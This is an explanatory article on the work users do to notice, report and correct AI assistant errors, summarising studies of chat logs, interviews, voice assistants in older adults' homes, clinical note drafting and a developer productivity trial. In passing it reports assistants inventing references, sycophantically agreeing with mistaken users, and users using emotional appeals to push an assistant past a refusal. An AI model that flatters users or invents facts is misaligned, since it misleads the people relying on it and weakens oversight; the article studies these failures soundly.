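# The burden on users of flagging and correcting AI errors, and how interface design can reduce it

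## What does a user have to do to correct an AI system?

People use AI assistants to write, program, look things up and plan purchases or trips. These assistants run on large language models, which compose text from patterns in their training text, and some of their answers contain invented facts or ignore part of the request. Developers catch some errors before release, but users have to find and correct the rest. This involves much more than clicking a thumbs-down button, and researchers in human–computer interaction were studying this kind of work decades before language models existed.

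Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to plan three days in Lisbon around a conference that opens on 14 May. The assistant suggests a flight, a hotel and two restaurants, but the flight lands on 15 May.

### Five steps

The user first has to notice the error, which takes attention. A wrong date reads as smoothly as a right one, and she must keep her own requirements in mind while reading a plan she did not write. This adds to her cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory. Researchers often measure cognitive load with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

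In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people tasks much like hers. One was an overnight trip to New York with a hotel budget, lunch on the Saturday and afternoon activities that needed no advance booking. Each participant read three answers, two of which broke one stated requirement. The requirements stayed on screen, and the researchers told participants to judge the answer against them. Participants whose assistant answered without first asking any questions reported noticing the error in 50% of the faulty answers. They reported this after the researchers had explained the error, so the true share may well be lower.

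Next she decides whether to act. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational agents. They drew on an idea from organisational psychology that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the mental effort, time and social awkwardness. For the traveller, this means a minute or two of her time and any awkwardness she feels about contradicting a polite and confident AI. How sure she is of the error also matters, probably more than one would guess. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases where they reported noticing the error, 90% where they only suspected that something was off, and 92% where they noticed nothing.

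The traveller then has to say what is wrong, which can be hard to put into words. She can correct a date in one sentence, but a plan that feels rushed is harder to describe. Several of the people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it for the model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted single errors in answers to difficult programming, mathematics and logic questions, then had two models revise the answers after objections of varying precision. The larger model repaired 95.6% of the errors when told how to fix them, 92.8% when told only what the problem was, and 89.7% when told only that something was wrong. For a much smaller model the figures were 80.8% (77.9% by another count in the same paper), 65.9% and 59.5%. Good wording seems to matter less with a stronger model,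 at least for errors that a model can find by rereading its own answer. It can't find a conference date that way if the traveller never mentioned it.

Waiting for the revision costs time, a few seconds in a chat and perhaps minutes if the assistant has to search for flights again.

Finally, she checks the revision. She has to check more than the date, because moving the arrival may have changed the fare, the number of hotel nights and the dinner booking. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an app that estimates a meal's nutrients from a photograph. When a user tells the app that the milk was almond milk, the portion options, weight and nutrient values may all change, and the regenerated record may also differ in places the user didn't mean to change. The verification burden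 is the time and mental effort it takes to decide whether an output is right, and the traveller bears it twice, once for the original plan and again for the revision. If the new plan is wrong too, she has to work out how to describe the error again.

### Flagging, correction and feedback

Flagging means marking an output as wrong or harmful without saying how to fix it. Correcting means telling the system what is wrong or what it should have produced, or editing the output directly. A thumbs-down on the Lisbon plan is a flag, while writing "The conference opens on the 14th, so I need to land on the 13th" or typing the new date into the itinerary is a correction.

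User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a comment or a report. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from behaviour, such as editing the text, retrying or abandoning the conversation. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) extends the idea to signals such as gaze. Papers differ on how to classify follow-up messages. Sharma and colleagues class corrections as explicit, whereas *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts a request to label the y-axis of a plot as implicit, because it implies dissatisfaction with the first answer. A workable test is whether the user meant to judge the answer. By this test, telling the system that a date is wrong is explicit feedback, while asking for axis labels is implicit because any judgement of the first plot has to be inferred.

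Corrections also differ in whom they help. The traveller who tells the assistant about the 14th wants to fix her own plan, and the developer may never learn of it. Clicking thumbs-down may help the developer or a later user, but her plan would still have her arriving a day late. In the meal app of Liu and colleagues, a correction repairs the current record but does not change the underlying model.

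Many corrections also would not help other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted objections from real conversations and had a model judge whether each should apply to every user who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. As an example of one that should not, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later adds that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but applying it to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe would make the assistant worse.

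### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance between what the person intends and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system displays and what the person needs to know, which is whether the action worked. The paper attributes the mental effort of using a system directly to these gulfs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still treats them as foundational.

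Their example of hard evaluation is an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. The meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to read it repeatedly and work out the rate mentally. Displaying the rate would save that work. The traveller is in a similar position if her plan reads "check in on Saturday". She has the information, but she must turn it into a date before she can compare it with the 14th.

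A chat window accepts any sentence, but it does not quite close the gulf of execution. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that in a conversation one can refer to what someone said earlier but cannot operate on it. The traveller can drag her arrival to another day in a calendar and see it move, but in a chat she has to describe the change and rely on the assistant to make it. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues complained of a model that apologised and then repeated the same answer.

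Correction is also harder when users are unsure what they want. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) describes people who start by judging the text a model has generated, which is demanding because no intermediate steps connect their goal to the output. The traveller knows her date, but if she had asked for "a relaxed few days", she might have discovered what she meant only by reading a plan that didn't suit her.

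Letting people state a correction in their own words narrows the gulf of execution. Liu and colleagues had 30 people correct faulty meal records in two ways: by searching a food database and editing fields by hand, or by telling the AI what to change and then inspecting the regenerated record. Median workload on the NASA-TLX, which runs from 0 to 100, was 55.0 for editing by hand and 35.8 for telling the AI. The gulf of evaluation remained, since participants still had to judge whether the new record matched what they meant. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) recasts this as a "validation gulf", the difficulty of verifying and understanding an AI's output, and argues that as models grow more capable, it may become impossible to bridge completely for many combinations of user and task. This is a conjecture about future systems, but it suggests that making corrections easier to request need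 not make the results easier to check.

### Asking for a fix or doing it oneself

Whether to ask at all is partly arithmetic. Take some purely illustrative numbers. Asking the assistant for a fix, including the wait and the check, takes the traveller 2 minutes and works with probability *p*. Fixing the plan herself takes 5 minutes and always works. If she asks first and falls back on her own editing when the request fails, her average cost in minutes is

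2 + (1 − *p*) × 5.

Suppose asking an AI system to fix an error takes 2 minutes, fixing it by hand takes 5, and the user fixes it by hand if the request fails. Asking first then saves time on average only if *p*, the probability that the request works, is above 0.4. More generally, when asking takes *a* minutes and fixing by hand takes *f*, asking first saves time only if *p* is greater than *a*/*f*. A two-minute request therefore never saves time on a fix that takes one minute by hand. If the five-minute fix is hard to describe and asking takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the request has to work more than 80% of the time.

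Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some realistic values for *p*. They took users' objections from real conversations and had the same two models revise the original answers, once with the user's objection and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. The last column applies the illustrative times to their results.

| Model | What the model received | Share fixed | Average minutes if the user asks first |
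|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | The user's objection | 89% | 2.55 |
| Larger | No objection | 70% | 3.50 |
| Smaller | The user's objection | 53% | 4.35 |
| Smaller | No objection | 26% | 5.70 |

These figures suggest that a specific objection is worthwhile with either model, but that a bare "try again" does more harm than good with the smaller one. The shares are uncertain, though, because a third model judged whether each revision had dealt with the objection, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

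The time difference between asking an AI to make a correction and making it by hand can also be much smaller than 2 minutes versus 5. In the meal study, people took a mean of about 50 seconds per record when they told the AI what to change and about 64 seconds when they edited by hand. Telling the AI halved the number of clicks but cut the time by only a fifth, perhaps because people spent some of the saved time waiting and inspecting. The comparison is rough because everyone edited by hand first, the two methods ran in different apps, and the researchers supplied the facts about each meal apart from the portion, so participants had to detect very little themselves.

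If a first request fails, the same threshold applies to the second, provided that *p* has stayed the same, which users have some reason to doubt. One participant told Sharma and colleagues that after two or three rounds of feedback the model starts reworking its earlier answers instead of finding new directions. The same participant stops giving feedback once the model has got basic things wrong more than twice. Another accepts a mediocre reply and repairs it by hand, saying, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting." This is sensible for the user, but the developer may never hear about the problem.

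The calculation also assumes that the traveller notices when a revision fails. If she skips the check, asking for a fix takes even less effort, but at a success rate of 89%, about one error in nine stays in a plan she has approved. Accepting an output that one should have rejected or checked is overreliance, and a quick, pleasant way of asking for fixes does not by itself prevent it.

### How the losses multiply

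Users have to complete several of these steps before anyone else hears of an error, so the share of errors that get through is the product of the shares that pass each step. Suppose, again only for illustration, that users notice half of all errors, object to 30% of those they notice, and word 40% of their objections clearly enough for someone to act on. Then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, so 6% of errors produce usable feedback.

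The trip-planning experiment measured something comparable to part of this chain. Participants whose assistant asked no questions named the planted error in 38% of the faulty answers, far above the 15% left after two steps in the illustration. But the questionnaire asked every participant which paragraphs they wanted changed and gave them a box to write in, so speaking up took almost no effort. Users outside a study aren't asked so directly, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites a figure of only 1–3% for the share who give ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

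Doubling any one of the three shares doubles the result, and the later steps attract designers because a report button is easier to improve than a reader's attention. But the share of errors that users notice limits the result. If users notice half of all errors, removing all friction (anything that slows the user down) after that point still cannot bring in more than half. If the smoother design also makes people read less closely, so that they notice 25% of errors instead of 50%, doubling the rate of objection only restores the original 6%. The developer then receives as many reports as before, but users miss 75 errors in 100 instead of 50.

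The small effort each step requires of users affects human oversight, people's practical ability to notice, correct and stop what an AI system does wrong. To the extent that developers and supervisors depend on users' reports, they learn only of the errors for which a user completes every step. When reports fall, the system may have improved or its users may have stopped looking, and developers and supervisors can't tell which from the count alone.

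The errors that users catch are also not a representative sample of the errors an AI system makes. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which 21 people each judged one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six people caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error. A developer who saw only those seven complaints would conclude that the assistant mostly ignores instructions and seldom gets a fact wrong, although participants saw both kinds of error equally often.

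## How often do users correct AI errors, and why do they hold back?

Estimates of how often users respond to a problem in an AI conversation range from under 4% of conversations to about 39%. These figures measure different things in different conversations, so the gap is poor evidence of any change in users' willingness to object. Errors that nobody noticed also usually leave no trace in chat logs. Recordings from people's homes show more clearly what follows an error, and interviews give some of the reasons users give up.

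### Friction in 249,834 conversations

The highest figure comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team's study of 249,834 randomly sampled conversations from the consumer chat site of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote questions to ask about each conversation, and Anthropic ran these through Clio, a tool in which a language model answers the questions and groups similar answers. The researchers saw only the totals for each group, not the conversations.

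The labelling model marked 124,224 conversations (49.7%) as containing a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment. This broad category includes invented facts, but also vague requests, links that the assistant can't open and rounds of clarifying questions.

The labelling model traced the friction to the user in 19.4% of these conversations, nearly always because the request left something out. It traced 38.6% to the assistant, mostly to things the assistant could not do (28.5%) and less often to invented content (8.3%). The largest group, 42.0%, had causes on both sides, typically a vague request that the assistant then misread.

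The figure for invented content is about 4% of all conversations, which almost certainly underestimates how often Claude invented something. A user who believes an invented fact carries on as normal, so the labelling model could mark the conversation only if it spotted the error itself, using just the transcript.

Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to repair the conversation, meaning to put it back on course after a misunderstanding or error, in 78.7% of conversations with visible friction. Users repaired the problem directly, by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing, in 49.7% of these conversations, and reworded the request in 22.3%. Friction appeared in 49.7% of all conversations, coincidentally the same figure, so about 39% of all conversations contained an active attempt at repair and about 25% a direct repair.

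"Active" responses include more than corrections, though, such as pasting in the text of a page the assistant couldn't open, or using urgency or emotional appeals to push the assistant past a refusal. Passive responses included changing the subject, or telling the assistant to fix the problem without saying what was wrong. So 78.7% is better read as an upper limit on how often users corrected something after friction appeared.

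The labelling model also judged whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, better understanding or an improved output.

| What the user did | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Probed for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question | 67.1% |
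| Repaired the problem directly (all kinds together) | 61.8% |

Rewording was less successful. When users changed only the language of a request, 19.8% of conversations ended unproductively, compared with 40.4% when they removed an image and tried again.

This doesn't mean that users should challenge the assistant instead of rewording. People who correct a factual error already know the right answer, while people who reword often don't know what went wrong, and the two groups probably face different problems. The outcome label is also unreliable when a mistaken user objects and the assistant gives way, because the transcript may well look like a problem solved. One of the 16 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said that the AI sometimes agrees even when the user is wrong. Researchers call a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate sycophancy, and the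 76.8% may include some cases of it.

It is hard to say how far to trust the labels in general. Shao and colleagues tuned each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. At first the model's labels matched their own 56% of the time, and they rewrote the questions until the match was 100% on the same sample. A perfect match on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations. Even if the labels had also matched on ten new conversations, their true accuracy could still be as low as about 70%. The privacy rules also prevented the team from checking any labels against the Claude conversations.

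The totals have other gaps. The team could not follow users from a failed chat to a new one. It recorded a restart in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but that figure leaves out everyone who closed the window instead of starting over in the same chat. The sample also excludes Anthropic's agentic products, such as Claude Code, where an assistant may take many steps before the user sees a result.

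Correcting errors matters most when they are costly, but the study is ambiguous about whether users do so. Users substantially reworked the output in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks and 60% of those about consequential ones, but in 52% of those with the highest stakes, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Between the last two groups, requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as closer scrutiny before the user relies on the output, and later as a possible weakening of human oversight. Either could be right, since users may ask for an explanation to check an answer, or may ask for one and then accept a wrong answer.

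Some of the friction was also useful. Topics where friction was common and mostly productive, such as software debugging, made up 33.0% of all topics but 40.8% of consequential or high-stakes tasks. An interface that removed every interruption would therefore remove some of the exchanges in which people found out what was wrong in serious tasks.

### A much lower count from ChatGPT

Sharma and colleagues cite a far smaller figure to support their own study. They write that only 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or 3.89%, contain feedback (the division gives 3.82%), and that much of it is as vague as "The flow is not natural". They credit the count to a dataset that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built from WildChat and introduced in *WILDFEEDBACK*.

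In the body of their paper, Shi and colleagues report different numbers. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange, 13,582 (9.1%) contained an expression of dissatisfaction and 5,447 (3.7%) an expression of satisfaction, which together make up the 12.8% they report as having any feedback signal. The 3.8% probably has a wider base, because the million conversations seem to include those that ended after a single answer, before the user wrote a second message that could contain an objection. The 9.1% is the better figure for comparing studies because its base and method are both documented.

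A model, in this case GPT-4, again did the labelling. It checked each message for nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision, a complaint about missing detail or a remark that a fact was wrong. On 50 conversations that people had also labelled, GPT-4 agreed with them only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50). The human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more (0.54), so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as dissatisfaction.

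Conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction contained about two dissatisfied messages each, so users who object once often object again. These conversations were two and a half times as common as those in which users expressed satisfaction, but Shi and colleagues warn that people are more likely to give feedback when they are unhappy. The large group who gave no feedback must therefore include many satisfied users, along with those who noticed nothing wrong and those who gave up.

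About 39% of the Claude conversations contain an active response to friction, while 9.1% of the ChatGPT conversations contain an objection. The different definitions alone could account for much of this gap. Suppose the traveller planning her trip to Lisbon pastes in her conference programme because the assistant could not open the link. Shao and colleagues would count both friction and an active response, but Shi and colleagues would probably count neither, because she has not expressed dissatisfaction.

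The ChatGPT conversations date from 2024 or earlier, while the Claude conversations date from spring 2026. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, which should reduce the need for correction, but people may also bring them harder tasks, which should increase it. The users are also different people, and Shao and colleagues describe WildChat's users as a skewed group.

The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap, but a better comparison seems possible. While testing their questions, Shao and colleagues ran them over 10,000 WildChat conversations. The share of those conversations with friction would show how much of the gap remains when the definition stays the same and only the models, users and dates change.

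### Errors and retries in older adults' homes

Neither study measured what share of errors users try to fix, because neither began with a list of errors. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) came closer in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. They placed smart speakers running Amazon's Alexa in 15 homes of older adults for four weeks. A recorder beside each speaker captured every interaction and the ten seconds after it.

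Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 went wrong, or about one in four. Many were failed attempts to fix an earlier failure. Mahmood and colleagues grouped each failure with the retries that followed it, which left 346 distinct errors. The table tracks these errors through the first two retries.

| Stage | Errors at this stage | Fixed | Dropped | Tried again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request fails | 346 | – | 108 | 238 |
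| First retry | 238 | 107 | 43 | 88 |
| Second retry | 88 | 26 | 18 | 44 |

Counting later retries, people fixed 160 of the 346 errors. They never retried 108 of the remaining 186, and they retried the other 78 at least once without success.

In these counts, the first retry worked in 45% of cases and the second in 30%, presumably because the easier errors had already been fixed. A second request was therefore less worthwhile than the first, yet people did not give up at a faster rate. They abandoned 31% of errors without a retry, 33% of those that remained after one retry and 29% of those that remained after two. This may mean that they judged each attempt afresh, although a mix of patient and impatient people could produce the same pattern.

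In 15 of the 632 failures, Alexa switched on by mistake and users had no request to repeat, so some of the 108 errors without a retry don't indicate reluctance. Users showed that they had noticed about 80% of breakdowns, either by reacting aloud or by trying again.

Users seldom gave explicit feedback. Mahmood and colleagues heard spoken or vocal feedback on only 87 of the 632 failures, including 14 instances of laughter and six of thanks. People said "no" 27 times and made a negative remark 10 times. Most often, they repeated the request (373 times), so a developer who looked only for complaints would have missed most of the failures.

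Interactions failed partly because people didn't know which words would work. Of 88 failed interactions with reminders, 69 happened when someone tried to stop a ringing reminder. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", as they might to a person, but Alexa needed a phrase such as "Stop". One 73-year-old woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine, then asked it to cancel the medicine. The ringing stopped only when she told it to cancel the alert. Neither the error rate nor the success of retries clearly improved as people gained experience over the four weeks.

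Alexa started the repair itself after only 29 of the 632 failures. These repairs succeeded more often than those that people started, which suggests that assistants could take on more of the work. But Alexa mostly started repairs when a request was incomplete, a problem that a single question can often fix.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to chat assistants. The Alexa in these homes did not run on a large language model, and people in only four of the homes tried a ChatGPT version that the researchers added halfway through. When Alexa failed, it often did nothing, did the wrong thing or said it didn't know, all of which are easier to notice than a wrong date in a well-written itinerary. Trying again usually took one sentence, yet people didn't retry after 31% of errors. Users of chat assistants may let more errors go without a retry, because a chat assistant's errors are harder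 to notice and take longer to explain.

### Four barriers to useful feedback

The interviews by Sharma and colleagues are more informative about why people stop retrying than counts of retries, which do not record people's reasons. Eleven of the 16 participants used AI assistants for demanding work such as programming and research, while the other five used them for simpler things such as medical questions and clothing recommendations.

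The researchers analysed what people said using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers keep to the point, say what they have evidence for, speak clearly and give as much information as the listener needs. For each maxim, the researchers looked for breaches by the assistant and by the user, and derived a barrier from each pair.

The barrier of common ground arises when the assistant loses track of what the conversation is for. It was the most frequent complaint, raised by 10 of the 16 participants. One described having to "spend hours telling it the right context or start a new chat". Starting a new chat clears the confusion, but it also loses everything the user had already explained.

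Verifiability is whether the user can tell that an answer is sound. One participant said that when the assistant lists five research papers, it makes up one or two of them. Checking every reference takes time, and people under pressure check less carefully. Another participant looks over the general structure of an answer without reading every line, and called this "more of a gut check".

Unlike the others, this barrier takes effect before the user has anything to correct. It may also be the most common. When the same researchers later coded sessions with ordinary ChatGPT in a writing experiment, they found verifiability failures in 54% of turns and each of the other three kinds in fewer than 5%. The tasks were short, which gave the assistant less time to lose context. Still, people may complain more about lost context than about unsupported claims because lost context is easier to see.

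The communication barrier is the difficulty of making oneself understood. A participant who used an assistant to produce charts could see that elements were in the wrong place but found it hard to describe where they should go. A clarifying question might have helped, but another participant said that the coding tool Cursor treats an instruction "as law" and doesn't ask questions. Several people also missed being able to tell from a colleague's face whether a comment had made sense.

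Informativeness is about quantity, and assistants can do too little or too much. One participant gave the assistant a list of metrics to cover, but it picked two or three, so the participant had to keep adding the rest. Another hesitated to give feedback on code without very specific instructions for each file, because otherwise the assistant "messes everything up". For this participant, asking for a correction risked new damage elsewhere.

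Users typically breach this maxim by saying too little. Many participants just repeated the request or told the assistant to try again, and one attributed this to "sheer laziness". That is probably too harsh, since a bare retry takes a few seconds and sometimes works, which makes it a sensible first step for anyone who doesn't yet know what went wrong.

### How failures and vague feedback feed each other

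Sharma and colleagues argue that the user's and the assistant's failures reinforce each other. Suppose the traveller gives the assistant her dates and a hotel budget, and the assistant forgets the budget. Annoyed, she writes "try again" without mentioning the budget, so the assistant changes the restaurants instead. She opens a new chat and types out her requirements again but forgets to say that she needs to arrive the day before the conference. Each decision saves her a little effort but leaves the assistant with less information to work from.

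Other studies offer some support for this. Shao and colleagues traced 42.0% of friction to both the user and the assistant. This is a similar kind of compounding, although they describe it as usually starting with the user's vague request, while in the interviews it usually starts with the assistant's mistake. Vague feedback is also a particular problem when the model is weak. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the smaller model fixed only about half as many problems when it was simply told to improve the answer as when it was given the user's own objection.

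But nobody has followed the whole cycle in a large number of conversations, and the participants were describing it from memory. The falling success of retries in the home study fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that some errors are hard to fix. Helping users give more specific feedback should break the cycle if vague feedback drives it, but would only add to their work if the errors are beyond the assistant's ability.

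### When people give up

Most participants who mentioned a limit gave a low one. One stops giving feedback once the assistant has got basic things wrong more than twice. Another abandons a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it isn't working. A third yells at the assistant three or four times and then opens a new chat. Some switch to other models, hoping one will solve the problem.

One participant, who had learned that a certain kind of task takes seven prompts, said they probably wouldn't try any more. This kind of giving up is the hardest to measure because a task the user never starts produces no conversation, so it can't appear as friction in the Claude data or as dissatisfaction in WildChat. If enough people behave this way, an assistant's recorded friction could fall while its users' opinion of it gets worse.

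Users also hold back because they lack knowledge. One participant sometimes wants to give feedback but refrains because "I'm also learning from its response". People often consult an assistant about subjects they don't know well, where they are badly placed to correct it. Making feedback easier to give would not change this, because they would still need an independent way to check the answer.

Four of the five less experienced participants said they hadn't known they could give feedback. Three, including the fifth participant, said ChatGPT had never prompted them to. All five tended to abandon a conversation when it went badly.

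None of the four barriers really covers this. A person who finds feedback too slow or too difficult has considered giving it, while these participants had not. Cutting the time to make a correction from two minutes to ten seconds would not help them unless they also learned that they could make one. It's not entirely clear what they had been unaware of. They may have overlooked the rating buttons, or they may not have realised that they could reply that an answer was wrong and get a better one. A more visible button would solve only the first problem. An assistant that occasionally asked whether its answer was right could solve both, though it would interrupt people who were satisfied.

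### What 16 interviews can establish

Interviews are good at showing that a reason exists. If one user in five had a particular reason for holding back, and the researchers had picked 16 users at random, there would be about a 3% chance (0.8^16) that none of them had it. The interviews are therefore unlikely to have missed common reasons, provided that people are aware of them and willing to mention them. People may be unwilling to mention embarrassment.

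The interviews are much less useful for estimating how common a reason is. Ten of the 16 people complained of lost context. Even if the sample had been random, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The experienced participants were volunteers from large technology companies and universities, who probably write better prompts than most people and know more about how assistants fail. Participants also described what they remembered doing, which may differ from what they actually do.

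The number of barriers may also reflect the framework used to find them. Sharma and colleagues analysed the interviews using four maxims and found four barriers, one for each maxim. Another framework might have divided the same remarks differently, or put motives such as not caring enough about the result in a separate category. One researcher coded all of the interviews, so there is no measure of whether someone else would have sorted the remarks the same way.

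The researchers identified the barriers from the 11 experienced users, then used the other five to check whether the findings extended to novices. Five people are too few to tell, because a reason shared by one in five novices would be absent from a random group of five about a third of the time.

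## Does checking and correcting AI output tire people out?

Workers who check a lot of AI output report more mental fatigue than others. But in the best-studied case, in which AI drafts clinicians' notes, most studies have found that clinicians feel less strained than they do without it, even though they have to read and edit the drafts.

People who call checking AI output tiring may mean that it takes time, that it feels demanding, or that fatigue builds up over many checks until people miss errors they would have caught when fresh. Researchers can measure the time directly, but they can learn how demanding the work feels only by asking. The claim about missed errors matters most for human oversight, but the main studies of clinicians, programmers and office workers did not test it directly.

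### Why checking differs from writing

A doctor who writes up a visit herself knows what she wants to record, and she is finished when she has recorded it. If she checks an AI draft instead, she doesn't know whether it contains errors or where they might be, and she can't tell when she has found the last one. She also has to sign the note, so she is responsible for anything she misses.

It is hard to know when to stop checking a draft, because each reading takes about as long as the one before but removes less risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of drafts contain an error and a careful reading catches 70% of those errors. Of every 100 drafts, 70 have no error and 9 have an error that the reader misses, so she finds nothing wrong with 79. The chance that one of these 79 contains an error is 9/79, or about 11%. If a second, equally careful reading also finds nothing, the chance falls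 to about 4%, and after a third it falls to about 1%. These last two figures are optimistic, because someone who overlooks an error once is probably more likely than average to overlook it again.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. A summary that leaves out a patient's allergy can read well, so the doctor has to remember the allergy or look it up. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers rated the AI-written summaries as equal to the physicians' in overall quality but found more errors in them, mostly omissions. Stoiacovici and colleagues therefore favour checking a draft against the patient's record over reading it for plausibility. This should catch more errors, but it repeats part of the work the AI was supposed to save.

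Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, argue that the burden of verification is part of supervising AI and not just a result of poor interface design. They connect it with Bainbridge's (1983) "ironies of automation", in which people must monitor the system that took over their work, and the monitoring may take more effort than the system saves.

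### What clinicians change in an AI draft

Ambient documentation tools record a clinician's conversation with a patient, transcribe it and draft a clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system about why they edit these drafts, in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

Seventeen of the 30 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which the tool had picked up when a nurse came into the room.

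Even more participants gave other reasons for editing. Twenty-five added detail that their specialty needs, 25 made changes for billing or legal reasons or to match the evidence, and 26 made the note shorter or more professional. Some of these edits still correct errors, as when a diagnosis that the clinician called possible appears as definite in the draft. Others add detail for a different purpose. For example, a neurosurgeon has to state how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has already tried, because the insurer may otherwise refuse to approve the operation.

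A more accurate model would therefore reduce the editing but not end it, because even a tool that transcribed every visit perfectly would lack the insurer's requirements unless someone supplied them.

The counts show how many people mentioned each reason, not how long each kind of edit takes. Of the 30 participants, 27 had used the tool for more than 50 visits, so the interviews probably missed clinicians who stopped using it because the editing was too much trouble.

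### How much time checking takes

The most detailed timing data come from *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), which studied 164 clinicians in 14 emergency departments of one American health system. The clinicians wrote some notes with an ambient AI tool and some without it, and the study compared each clinician's editing time for the two kinds. Clinicians took about as long to revise an AI draft as to revise their own. The typical difference was about ten seconds more for an AI-assisted note, with a plausible range from one minute less to a minute and a half more.

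The tool may still have saved time. For an ordinary note, the measure started only once a first draft existed, so it left out the writing that the AI does for the clinician. But it also excluded any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it may miss some of the most thorough checking, such as when a clinician sits still and reads a long paragraph carefully.

Other studies suggest the total time falls slightly. Gong and colleagues reviewed a randomised trial in which 238 physicians used an ambient tool (Nabla or DAX Copilot) or none. Documentation time fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX Copilot. Across eight studies, the savings ranged from 0.9 to 3 minutes per appointment. However, Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low because most studies were observational and their results varied widely.

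Users themselves estimate larger savings. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT. These users thought AI saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. They also reported spending 128 minutes a day on documentation, compared with 115 minutes for the other respondents. AI may not have caused the difference, since trainee doctors made up about half of the users but only a tenth of the others, and people with more paperwork have more reason to try a chatbot. But the time saved is hard to estimate accurately, because users have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

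Part of the saving may also come from checking less. Users said they checked 70% of AI outputs line by line before putting them in the record. If, for example, a user produced ten documents a day and a full check took three minutes, checking the remaining three documents would take nine minutes, about a third of the 26 minutes saved. The skipped checks matter because 64% of the users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record.

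AI tools made skilled software developers slower in a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems (Becker and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). According to the abstract, as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI tools.

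Particle.news' *Study Finds AI Coding Assistants Slow Experienced Developers by 19%* reports that developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% but took 19% longer with it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up generated code. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of cleanup, so cleanup does not account for the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting and reading suggestions, including those they rejected.

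AI could offer little help in these conditions. The developers knew their own code well and could already work quickly in it. They also used models from early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much more capable models have since replaced. The trial is good evidence that checking can take more time than AI saves, but not that it usually does so now.

METR's February 2026 follow-up does not settle the matter, because the choice of participants or tasks may have skewed its results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR described its evidence on newly recruited developers as "very weak".

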